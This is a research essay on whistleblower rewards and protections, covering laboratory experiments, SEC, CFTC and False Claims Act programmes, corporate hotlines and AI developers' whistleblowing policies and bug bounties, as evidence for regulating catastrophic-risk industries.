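In survey experiments for *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering fraud by their employer under different laws, which offered protection, imposed a duty to report, fined people for silence, or paid a low or high reward. In some cases, offering money made people less willing to report. According to Schmolke and Utikal's summary, employees with strong moral motives gave similar answers under every law, while those with weak ones responded most to high rewards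 and fines. A small reward might therefore be the worst choice, because it could offend the first group without persuading the second. But the differences between the laws were small, and participants did not have to actually report anyone.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* also describes an experiment in which financial incentives discouraged reporting in certain contexts. One likely context is a programme with a threshold, like the SEC's $1 million. An employee who finds a smaller fraud learns that the state will not pay for the report, and may conclude that the fraud isn't worth reporting. A programme that pays only for violations might also discourage someone who finds a danger that breaks no law, though that is a guess.

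The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from real workplaces. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Among employees who first saw examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, 15 percent reported an absence without a reward, but only 10 percent did when offered money. Among those guaranteed that their reports would have no consequences, the reward raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent. Fiorin concludes that people dislike being paid to harm their peers.

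In most of the laboratory games, rewards increased reporting rather than discouraging it. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, even a net gain of €0.20 increased reporting, although the theory predicts that small rewards discourage it most. They also cite two earlier experiments, by Breuer on tax evasion and by Stikeleather on theft from a company, in which rewards led to more reports. Butler and colleagues expected rewards to weaken the effect of public approval, but found that the two worked best together.

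The exception in Butler's game is the setting where the public knew about its loss but could not respond. Butler and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the reward may have cancelled out a moral motive. But the result comes from 46 employees, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test for this effect.

Differences in whom the report hurts could explain much of the disagreement. Fiorin's employees reported colleagues for missing work, and they knew what might happen to those colleagues. The students in the games reported an anonymous person who had just taken money from others. A warning about a catastrophic danger resembles the games in that the harm it could prevent is far greater than any penalty, but it also resembles Fiorin's study because the whistleblower's friends may lose their jobs if the project is halted. Payment probably deters some people from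 reporting, but the evidence doesn't justify ruling out payment altogether.

A programme could also make payment less awkward by offering rewards that benefit others instead of the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these prosocial rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash. They studied companies' internal programmes, but a state programme could do the same by letting whistleblowers direct awards to charity. That would suit people like those in Beri and Baker's cases, where moral motives were about three times as common as financial ones.

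In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki argues that concern for others is a crucial motive for both internal and external reports. Iwasaki therefore rejects the common criticism that paying for reports of environmental violations would greatly discourage employees from telling their employer first. This argument is more encouraging than Iwasaki's own model, in which a large enough reward eliminates internal reports, but it still needs a direct test.

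### Protection and false reports

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested whether protection attracts less reliable reports. The experiment had 648 participants in six versions of a game, and the main comparison used 240 of them. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule to gain 50 points at the expense of a third party. An employee saw the choice and could ask a prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer had broken the rule. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a 60-point fine.

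Half the employees were unproductive, and employers did better by dismissing them. In the version with protection, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report, so unproductive employees had a good reason to report an innocent employer.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employee reports a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employee reports a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
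| Unproductive employee reports an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employee reports an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutor investigates after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Employer with an unproductive employee breaks the rule | 38% | 39% |
| Employer with a productive employee breaks the rule | 42% | 56% |

With protection, employees reported far more of the real misconduct, but prosecutors became less willing to investigate and employers did not behave any better. On these figures, the share of reports that were true fell from about 71 to 57 percent, and the share of misconduct that prosecutors uncovered fell from about 71 to 61 percent.

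The prosecutors' caution made financial sense. They lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer, while investigating a guilty one left them 10 points better off than ignoring the case. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if more than two thirds of reports were true. Reports met that threshold without protection but not with it. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran further versions of the game and found that false reports could not fully explain the prosecutors' caution.

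Investigating reports of a possible catastrophe can be worthwhile even if few of them are true. If the prosecutor lost 1,000 points instead of 20 for ignoring a guilty employer, one true report in 50 would be enough to justify investigating. A regulator responsible for such dangers should expect many mistaken reports and have enough staff to check them.

Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, got a more encouraging result with 147 students. In their game, a manager could embezzle money from a third party, an employee could report it, and every report led to an investigation. The manager could then entrust money to the employee, who could return some of it at a profit to both, or take money from the employee. Some employees had immunity, so the manager could take nothing from them after a report. Some had anonymity, so the manager chose whether to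 entrust or take money before learning whether they had reported. Others had both protections.

With neither protection, managers embezzled 41 percent of the time. Immunity reduced this to 24 percent, and immunity with anonymity reduced it to 8 percent. True reporting rose from 72 percent with no protection to 89 percent with both, while false reporting rose from 13 to 54 percent. Because so little embezzlement remained with both protections, only about one report in seven was true. A low share of true reports can therefore mean that a law is deterring misconduct.

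Some of this improvement may have come from experience, because immunity always came in the second half of a session and managers embezzled less after someone had reported them. But fewer managers entrusted money to their employee when employees had both anonymity and immunity (17 percent) than when they had anonymity alone (34 percent). A similar drop in trust could matter in a laboratory or a control room, where people need to share information to work safely.

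Protection deterred misconduct in one game but not the other. The most obvious difference between the games is that Wallmeier and Promann guaranteed an investigation, while Mechtenberg and colleagues let a prosecutor decide whether to investigate. The games differed in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that protection deters wrongdoing only if somebody acts on the reports.

Both games probably overstate how many false reports a real law would attract, because they protected anyone who reported, including people who knew their accusation was false. The reasonable-belief standard denies protection to those people if a court can identify them.

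### Small stakes and certain knowledge

An employee who lost her job in Mechtenberg's game lost 40 points, worth €2.67, and could earn again in the next round. A real whistleblower may lose a career and, at an AI company, valuable equity. The games can show whether a reward or protection changes behaviour, but not how large a reward must be to outweigh a loss like that.

Surveys can describe a larger loss, but people are poor at predicting how they would react to it. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) found that employees who considered hypothetical cases underestimated how much retaliation affects real decisions to report. Feldman and Lobel's survey may therefore understate the importance of protection.

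Most of the decisions in the games were partly hypothetical too. Participants said in advance what they would do if someone broke the rules, and the game carried out their choice only if someone did. In Butler's game, managers broke the law in about 8 percent of firms, and only three of the 103 firms had both a law-breaking manager and an employee whose decision to report took effect. Butler and colleagues cite a review of dozens of studies, which found that when this method showed an effect, the effect also appeared when people decided on the spot. But the method may miss the fear or anger of someone who has just discovered a danger.

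The games run by Butler and by Schmolke and Utikal also counted only one randomly chosen witness's decision, so nobody could wait for a colleague to report first. On a real project with 50 informed employees, each might wait for someone else to report.

Several of the experiments involve harm to outsiders. In Butler's, the clearest example, the public lost money if the manager broke the law, but the loss was certain and came to $1 per person. No witness in these games had to decide whether to report a small chance of a very large harm. The witnesses also knew for certain what the wrongdoer had done, so every false report was a lie. An engineer who doubts a safety test may be honestly mistaken, and the games did not test how rewards or protection would affect her.

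That leaves the most important case for catastrophic risk untested. Uncertainty could weaken both motives, since the engineer may feel less obliged to report a danger that might not exist and less confident of receiving a reward. It could also make protection more valuable to her, because her employer can easily punish her for a mistaken warning.

Researchers could safely test how the conditions for a reward affect whether people act on a warning sign. A group might work on a project that pays each member $20 but has a 5 percent chance of wiping out the earnings of 50 people in another room. One member would see an unreliable test result and could halt the project, but then everyone in the group would lose their $20. In some groups, that member would receive a reward only if the project had broken a rule, and in others only if an expert confirmed the danger. The member would have to decide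 whether to halt the project before anyone knew if the 50 people would lose their money.

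## What financial-fraud reward programmes have achieved

People who report real fraud for a reward risk their careers, whereas participants in the laboratory games risked a few euros. Private citizens filed 12,643 qui tam lawsuits between 1987 and 2018 and received more than $7 billion in rewards, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2011.

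These records are harder to interpret than an experiment because Congress did not assign the rewards at random. It offered them where it already suspected a lot of fraud, so a rise in reports after a new law could come from the money, the publicity or an increase in fraud. The better studies compare companies or courts that were similar until the reward changed for only some of them.

### Whether money brings people forward

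In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than the SEC or the auditors did. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam usually applies, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

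Rewards may not explain all of this large gap, because hospitals differ from banks and software companies in other ways. Nurses, coders and clerks may all handle a false medical bill, and any of them might notice that the treatment never happened, whereas only a few people in a bank's finance department may see a false entry in its accounts.

Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing courts instead of industries. They studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, by raising the damages or penalties available or by strengthening their position in settlement talks. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in that appeals court's region.

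The method compares changes in the affected courts with changes elsewhere. If lawsuits rose from 100 to 120 in the affected courts and from 100 to 112 elsewhere, eight of the extra 20 would be attributed to the ruling and the other 12 to nationwide trends. Appeals courts assign three judges to each case at random, so the rulings were probably not a response to a local rise in fraud.

After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, the share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

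Employers often complain that rewards tempt staff to bypass internal channels. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing, though in an earlier version of the research, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), only half had done so. People were less likely to report internally at firms with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. The data can't show how many employees reported internally and never sued, so a decline in their number would go unnoticed.

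Nguyen and Perez (2018) found less favourable results for state false claims acts, which reward people for exposing fraud against Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states and the federal government fund together. Stronger state incentives did not increase the number of qui tam suits or change their quality, and government agencies pursued fewer civil cases of their own. One possible explanation is that Medicaid whistleblowers could already sue under the federal act, so a state reward added little.

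Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging" in their survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. That seems fair, but the largest estimated effect comes from the weakest comparison, between healthcare and all other industries. The studies with better comparisons measure the effect of somewhat increasing an existing reward, and they find a small effect or none. A legislator considering rewards for an industry that has none would want to know the effect of introducing them, and the healthcare comparison comes closer to measuring that.

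### Whether rewards deter fraud

Deterrence is harder to measure, because researchers normally see only the frauds that get caught. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and the authorities catch 30. A reward law then reduces fraud to 70 cases a year and raises the share caught to 40 percent, so the authorities catch 28. Fraud has fallen by 30 percent, but the number of known cases has hardly changed.

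Dodd-Frank's effect is also hard to measure because the law covered every listed company at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, uses companies that were already exposed to whistleblower rewards under state law. Some state false claims acts can reward a person who exposes a corporate fraud that cost the state's pension fund money, so Dodd-Frank changed less for companies in which such a fund owned shares. Compared with those companies, the ones newly exposed to whistleblower rewards became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud.

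In earlier work described by the University of Chicago's business school, Lee estimated that the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent and that the SEC programme reduced it by a similar amount. The estimates differ in size but agree in direction. Their main weakness is that companies in which state pension funds invest may differ from other companies, and the financial crisis shortly before 2011 could have affected the two groups differently.

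Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) found that, for at least two years after an employee accused them of financial wrongdoing, companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced no accusation. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company's conduct is at its worst, and unusually bad conduct tends to return closer to normal the next year. The accusations in the study came from retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, which pays no reward, so the study is evidence that reports change companies' behaviour but doesn't test the effect of rewards.

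The largest savings appear in Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, a study of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. According to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, Leder-Luis combined Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016 with records of whistleblower lawsuits and grouped the lawsuits by type of fraud into four case studies. For each, he built a comparison from other Medicare spending that had followed the same trend before the lawsuits. If spending on the disputed treatment then fell below the comparison, he attributed the difference to the lawsuits.

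Settlements worth about $1.9 billion led to savings of about $18.9 billion, so most of the benefit came from bills that hospitals stopped sending rather than from money the government got back. But Leder-Luis studied successful lawsuits about frauds large enough to show up in national spending, so the typical lawsuit surely saves much less. And lower spending is a saving only if patients didn't need the treatment.

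### Whether whistleblowers help investigators

Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde studied what difference a whistleblower makes once the authorities take on a case. According to Compliance Week's *Study*, they matched government records of employees' allegations with all SEC and Justice Department enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. In the version they published in 2018, cases with a whistleblower began sooner, and in those cases companies paid roughly $90 million more in penalties and guilty executives spent about two years longer in prison.

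Whistleblowers may be drawn to the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for company size and the seriousness of the violation, but they could not adjust for anything missing from the records. The earlier start is less open to this objection and matters more for safety, since an insider can tell investigators which documents to ask for.

### What became of the whistleblowers

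Earlier research suggested that employees lose badly by coming forward. Of the 17 employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could trace, 82 percent were fired, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 people and found similar reprisals but a less bleak aftermath.

In their lawsuits, most of the whistleblowers said the company had ignored the problem they raised. It tried to cover the problem up in 10 percent of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent. More than a third of the whistleblowers lost their jobs, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. These accounts come from people who were suing the company, and they leave out employees who had no reason to sue because their manager listened and fixed the problem.

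The average whistleblower found new work within about a year. Among 89 whose careers the researchers could follow on a professional networking site, 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left, though 35 percent changed industry. Compared with colleagues of the same sex and similar age in similar positions at the same firm, whistleblowers earned up to 8.6 percent less in the long term, or about $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 21 years, ignoring interest.

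These findings are weak grounds for telling a potential whistleblower that the risk is worth taking. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing. The reward is also an average, and in the 2019 version of the research only 30 percent of cases ended in a settlement. For the San Francisco safety researcher with nearly $2 million in equity, $140,000 would replace about 7 percent of what she stood to lose.

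### The agencies' own figures

By the end of fiscal 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, runs a similar but smaller programme. It awarded more than $390 million between 2014 and 2025, in cases that led to over $3.2 billion in sanctions, according to Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014*.

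| | SEC, fiscal 2024 | SEC, fiscal 2025 | CFTC, fiscal 2024 | CFTC, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | about 25,000 | about 27,000 | 1,744 | 1,697 |
| Tips without the two most frequent filers | about 11,000 | about 15,000 | n/a | n/a |
| Successful claimants | 47 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Total awarded | $255 million | $60 million | $42 million | $4.6 million |
| Tips per successful claimant | about 530 | about 560 | about 145 | about 570 |
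| Award money per tip | $10,200 | $2,200 | $24,100 | $2,700 |

On these figures, the value of a tip fell in a year by more than three quarters at the SEC and by almost nine tenths at the CFTC. Neither ratio measures a whistleblower's real chances, because the awards in one year are for tips from several years before. Before paying an award, an agency has to investigate, win or settle the case, collect the money and decide who deserves a share.

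Dividing a year's awards by the same year's tips understates the success rate when tips are increasing and awards take years. Suppose one tip in 200 earns an award, always five years later. An agency that received 10,000 tips five years ago and 20,000 this year would make 50 awards this year, which suggests that one tip in 400 succeeds, half the true rate. The SEC's accounts show a similar delay between an award and its payment. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $60 million but paid out $170 million, much of it presumably owed from earlier years.

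Many tips also come from people with no inside knowledge. In fiscal 2025, 28 percent of tips were about market manipulation and 27 percent about fraudulent investment offers, which customers and traders can often spot. Only 11 percent were about corporate disclosures and finances. The odds of an award are better judged from people who apply after a case has succeeded. That year, the SEC gave awards to 48 applicants and turned down 275, so about one in seven succeeded.

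Awards then rose sharply. The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Fuson (2026) reported in September that the CFTC had granted 15 awards, also worth more than $158 million, in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*. In November the CFTC awarded more than $11 million to another 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

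The False Claims Act is older and recovers more. It brought in over $59 billion between 1986 and 2018, nearly half of it from healthcare. The Justice Department reported that whistleblowers filed 979 qui tam suits in fiscal 2024 and that the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the act that year.

### Backlogs, repeat filers and very large awards

Whistleblowers' lawyers complain most about delay. One told the National Law Review of "extremely meritorious" CFTC applications that had waited more than four years. In fiscal 2025 the CFTC had about 203 award applications and granted three (whistleblower.law, *The CFTC's 2025 Whistleblower Report*, 2026). The lawyer Stephen Kohn called the programme "in crisis", noting that it had $212 million available for awards (Whistleblower Network News, *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*).

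The awards the CFTC announced in September 2026 came to about two fifths of everything it had awarded in the previous eleven years, so the programme was still making awards, though slowly. The SEC's record also shows that a few months' figures can mislead. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, yet finished the year with more awards than in either of the previous two. But late payment does little for a whistleblower who has lost a salary and has a mortgage, and it may discourage colleagues from reporting. The CFTC's inspector general has started auditing the CFTC programme, according to the CFTC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

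Repeat filers are a different kind of burden. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025, 44 percent of the total, and over 14,000 the year before. In *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the law firm Carlton Fields doubted that the pair's tips were useful and suggested that the programme was levelling off, since everyone else had sent about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024. But everyone else sent about 15,000 in 2025, so the programme doesn't appear to have levelled off.

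The SEC can permanently bar a person who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. The rule covers only award claims, so it does not apply to someone who sends thousands of tips but never claims an award.

Awards are also very uneven. By August 2026 the SEC had awarded $88 million for the fiscal year, nearly 90 percent of it to three people, according to Whistleblower Network News. The other 22 recipients shared roughly $10 million, an average of less than half a million dollars each. In *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), the Institute for Legal Reform, a business group, proposed capping qui tam awards at $15 million. It said the cap would have saved at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years, which means those ten awards averaged more than $80 million.

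Awards are a share of the sanction, so the biggest frauds are meant to bring the biggest awards. A senior executive who knows about a billion-dollar fraud may have tens of millions to lose by reporting it, which is a reason to offer large awards for large frauds. But an ordinary employee deciding whether to report can't count on a large award. Most people would prefer a likely $500,000 to a small chance of $80 million, even when the small chance is worth more on average.

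The institute would also cap whistleblowers' awards at 10 percent if they sued without first using an internal reporting system, because it believes qui tam undermines companies' compliance programmes. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce internal reporting, which is evidence against this. However, the proposal concerns people who skip internal reporting, and those who had done so tended to work for firms where it was least likely to help.

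### Dependence on an agency's appetite for enforcement

The SEC and CFTC can reward whistleblowers only for cases they bring. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), 22 percent fewer than the year before according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion. Even if every case had qualified for the maximum award and the SEC had collected every dollar, whistleblowers would receive less than $330 million from that year's actions.

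SEC chairman Paul Atkins replied that actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement. Others have argued that the whistleblower programme itself is healthy. Sean McKessy, former head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw "reason for cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), partly because officials had recommended 82 more awards. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, noted that the SEC had cut its staff by 17 percent but expected to owe large sums in future awards.

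The awards made in 2026 are mostly for tips and cases from earlier years. Their rise seems to support the optimists, but it is very weak evidence of how the SEC will treat a tip it receives today. If fewer cases now mean fewer awards later, the drop may not appear until about the end of the decade. By then, whistleblowers will have relied on out-of-date figures for several years when deciding to take the risk of reporting.

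Qui tam is less exposed to this problem because a relator can continue a case without the government, although the government can still end it, as it did with Brook Jackson's.

### What carries over from fraud to safety

The finding most likely to carry over to high-risk technology industries is that some employees who would otherwise stay silent will report for money, even at risk to their careers. That finding does not depend on what the employee reports, and neither does the finding that insiders help the authorities act sooner. The SEC gives weight to information about violations that are still causing harm. In one recent case, it awarded about $2 million to a person whose tip led to an investigation and helped to stop a fraud in progress.

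The US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement against contracts that restrict whistleblowing would be even easier to copy. In fiscal 2024 it brought 11 cases over attempts to stop people talking to it, more than in any earlier year, and one ended in an $18 million fine. A safety regulator could bring similar cases without first proving that anything was dangerous.

Other parts of the programmes' record depend on the nature of fraud. A fraud usually leaves documents that are themselves the offence. If a hospital bills Medicare for an operation and the patient's chart shows that none took place, an investigator needs only the bill and the chart. But experts can agree on the result in a test log from a reactor or an AI model and still disagree about whether the next step is safe.

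This also affects how much staff time it takes to sort tips. If an accountant can dismiss a worthless securities tip in half an hour, 12,000 such tips would occupy about three accountants for a year. If dismissing a technical tip took an engineer a day, the same number would occupy about 50 engineers, in fields where regulators already struggle to hire.

Fraud can also be measured in money. The amount stolen determines the sanction, the sanction determines the reward, and the total recovered shows Congress that the programme pays for itself. Leder-Luis could estimate the monetary value of deterrence because Medicare records every bill. When a regulator stops a reactor modification in time, there is no such record of the accident it might have caused, and nobody can be sure that the accident would have happened. The company's losses from the delay, however, would be easy to add up. A safety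 programme that worked perfectly could therefore look like an expensive source of false alarms, and might lose its funding.

The third difference is that money can repair much of the harm from fraud. The SEC returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 harmed investors in fiscal 2026. Delay matters less when an agency can fully compensate the victims. Dey and colleagues treat longer Justice Department investigations as a good sign, because they suggest that the tips were worth pursuing. But when a tip is about a danger to life, a longer investigation leaves people at risk for longer.

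Medicare savings also came largely from the fact that many hospitals were sending the same kind of false bill, so a lawsuit against one could deter the others. But a project that could cause a catastrophe may be the only one of its kind, so the first report has to stop that project, and deterring later ones would not be enough.

These differences matter less for safety problems that closely resemble fraud. If a manufacturer forges a test certificate, or an AI developer tells the public that a model passed a test it failed, there is a document, a false statement and a violation that a court can recognise. The record of fraud programmes gives good reason to think that rewards would expose more of these cases, but much less reason to think they would help with a danger that managers openly accept, such as the sticking valve.

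## What companies' own hotlines, bounties and red teams find

A company hotline can take a report about a sticking valve even if no law requires the valve to work, so on paper internal channels are broader than most whistleblower statutes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their whistleblowing policies cover credible safety concerns that may not breach any specific policy. At one of these companies, the billing engineer could report a dangerous but lawful release internally, even though California law would not protect that report.

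Speed is the best argument for reporting internally first, since the people who receive the report may be able to stop the work the same day. A government official has to find out what the project is, request the records and wait while the company's lawyers review them. Internal investigators also have easier access to experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their investigators could consult the company's AI specialists in confidence, whereas a regulator may have no staff who have trained a large model.

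Reporting internally also exposes technical secrets to fewer people. But these advantages matter little if employees don't use the channel, or if the people who run it want the project to go ahead.

### Two million hotline reports

The best evidence on hotlines comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), a study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms, supplied about 15 years of anonymised records. Stubben and Welch measured how actively employees used each company's system, for example by the number of reports, and compared this with the company's fines and lawsuits.

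According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the study found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. In an earlier version of the study, a company whose staff used the hotline one standard deviation more than average, which would put it in roughly the top sixth, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years.

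Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that a large number of reports may mean that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them, rather than that the company has more problems. Many executives seem to believe the opposite. According to an article about the study on NAVEX's website, compliance officers said that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. A company can also have zero reports because it hasn't told its staff that the hotline exists.

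The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company probably has both a busy hotline and fewer reasons for anyone to sue it. According to the same article, companies with active systems tended to be older and more profitable. Welch also said, in an interview summarised by JD Supra, that these companies had fewer whistleblower reports to outside authorities. That is good news if managers had fixed the problems, but bad news if employees had given up after reporting internally, and a count of outside reports can't show which happened.

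The findings are also limited by what the reports were about. JD Supra's account puts human resources matters at the top of the list. The average company in the data received nearly 2,000 reports, so whoever reads them would have to pick out a report about, say, an untested reactor pump from complaints about bullying and expenses. Lawsuits and fines are a reasonable measure of how well a company handles those complaints, but they are a very poor measure of how it would handle a safety report.

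### Whether employees know and trust the channel

The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an association for people who work in corporate compliance, regularly surveys employees about misconduct. In its 2020 survey of American workers, 86 percent of those who had seen misconduct said they reported it, up from 69 percent in 2017. But 79 percent of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent. Such a large rise in three years calls for caution, and the pandemic or changes in the survey may explain part of it, but even a rate of 44 percent would give employees good reason to hesitate before reporting.

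An expert panel examined Boeing's safety culture for the Federal Aviation Administration and reported in February 2024, drawing on more than 250 interviews. It found that employees were confused about which of the company's several reporting systems to use and when, and that some doubted the systems would protect them from retaliation. It also found that senior managers and other staff viewed the company's safety culture differently. Adding another channel without explaining its purpose can therefore increase confusion.

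The evidence from AI companies is thinner. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One knew little about the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". People who agree to such an interview are probably warier of their employer than their colleagues, and the appeal gives no percentages. A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI insiders, may supply some. It asks staff about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up, and tries to screen out outsiders with questions about the industry that only insiders should find easy.

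AIWI has also collected case studies of whistleblowers in AI and other technology companies. In most of them, the person went outside the company only after raising the concern internally had failed. The collection leaves out people whose managers listened, since those cases seldom become public, so it can't show how often internal reports succeed. It does suggest that when someone reports a problem outside, the company has usually already had a chance to deal with it.

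Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they would support an internal whistleblower channel. An employee who heard about the letter might well wonder how the company would treat an actual report.

### What the AI developers' policies promise

In 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI developer with a public whistleblowing policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*. By June 2026, Anthropic had published one for breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but its broader policy on violations of law and company rules remained internal. Google and Meta still had not published their full policies, but both described them to the Future of Life Institute.

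The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features. The table shows the scores for the features that matter most to someone reporting a dangerous project.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the right to report to outside authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Lets investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
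| Separate channel for reports about executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| States that NDAs cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports of broken AI safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average of all 29 features | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

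Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a company that scored zero may have rules that it keeps private.

OpenAI's zero for anonymity should also be read with caution. The company told the institute that it accepts anonymous reports and uses technical measures to protect the sender, but the institute did not find a way for investigators to write back. This matters more for a report of a technical danger than for one of a stolen laptop, because an investigator who can't ask which test the report refers to may have to close the case.

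Policies also differ in who receives a report. At OpenAI, the board, the legal and compliance department and human resources all have a role, and staff can also use an external reporting line. In mid-2026, Meta was still writing its procedure for reports about catastrophic risks, and planned to send every one to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Staff may hesitate to report because the Chief AI Officer leads the work that these reports would criticise. Witnesses in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment hesitated when the person receiving the report had gained from the misconduct.

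A channel for reporting concerns to the board is the obvious remedy when executives have approved a dangerous practice, but the institute gave Anthropic and Meta no points for one. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires partly fill this gap, but a company could train and release a model between reports.

Appeals are the weakest feature in the table. If an investigator at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta decides that a release is safe enough, the policies the institute examined give the employee who raised the concern no formal right to an independent review. Only Google scored any points for appeals, and it got half marks. The policies score better on covering former staff, although OpenAI's survey answer did not list them among the people its policy protects from retaliation.

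None of the nine companies scored anything for measuring whether its system works, for checking on whistleblowers in the year after an investigation, or for having an outsider certify the system. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute. Protecting secret technology is therefore a poor excuse for AI companies to withhold the number of reports and how long each took to resolve.

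A good policy is also less effective if a company pursues its critics. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach, which employees deciding whether to speak up will probably remember better than anything in the code of conduct.

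### What AI companies pay outsiders to find

Bounties reach people a hotline can't, because anyone with skill and a computer can look for flaws in a public model. The most valuable find for AI companies is usually a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of questions. The table describes three programmes as they stood in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

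| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Failures of the filters on harmful biological questions; security flaws | Failures of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products |
| Participants | Private programme | By invitation or application | Almost anyone |
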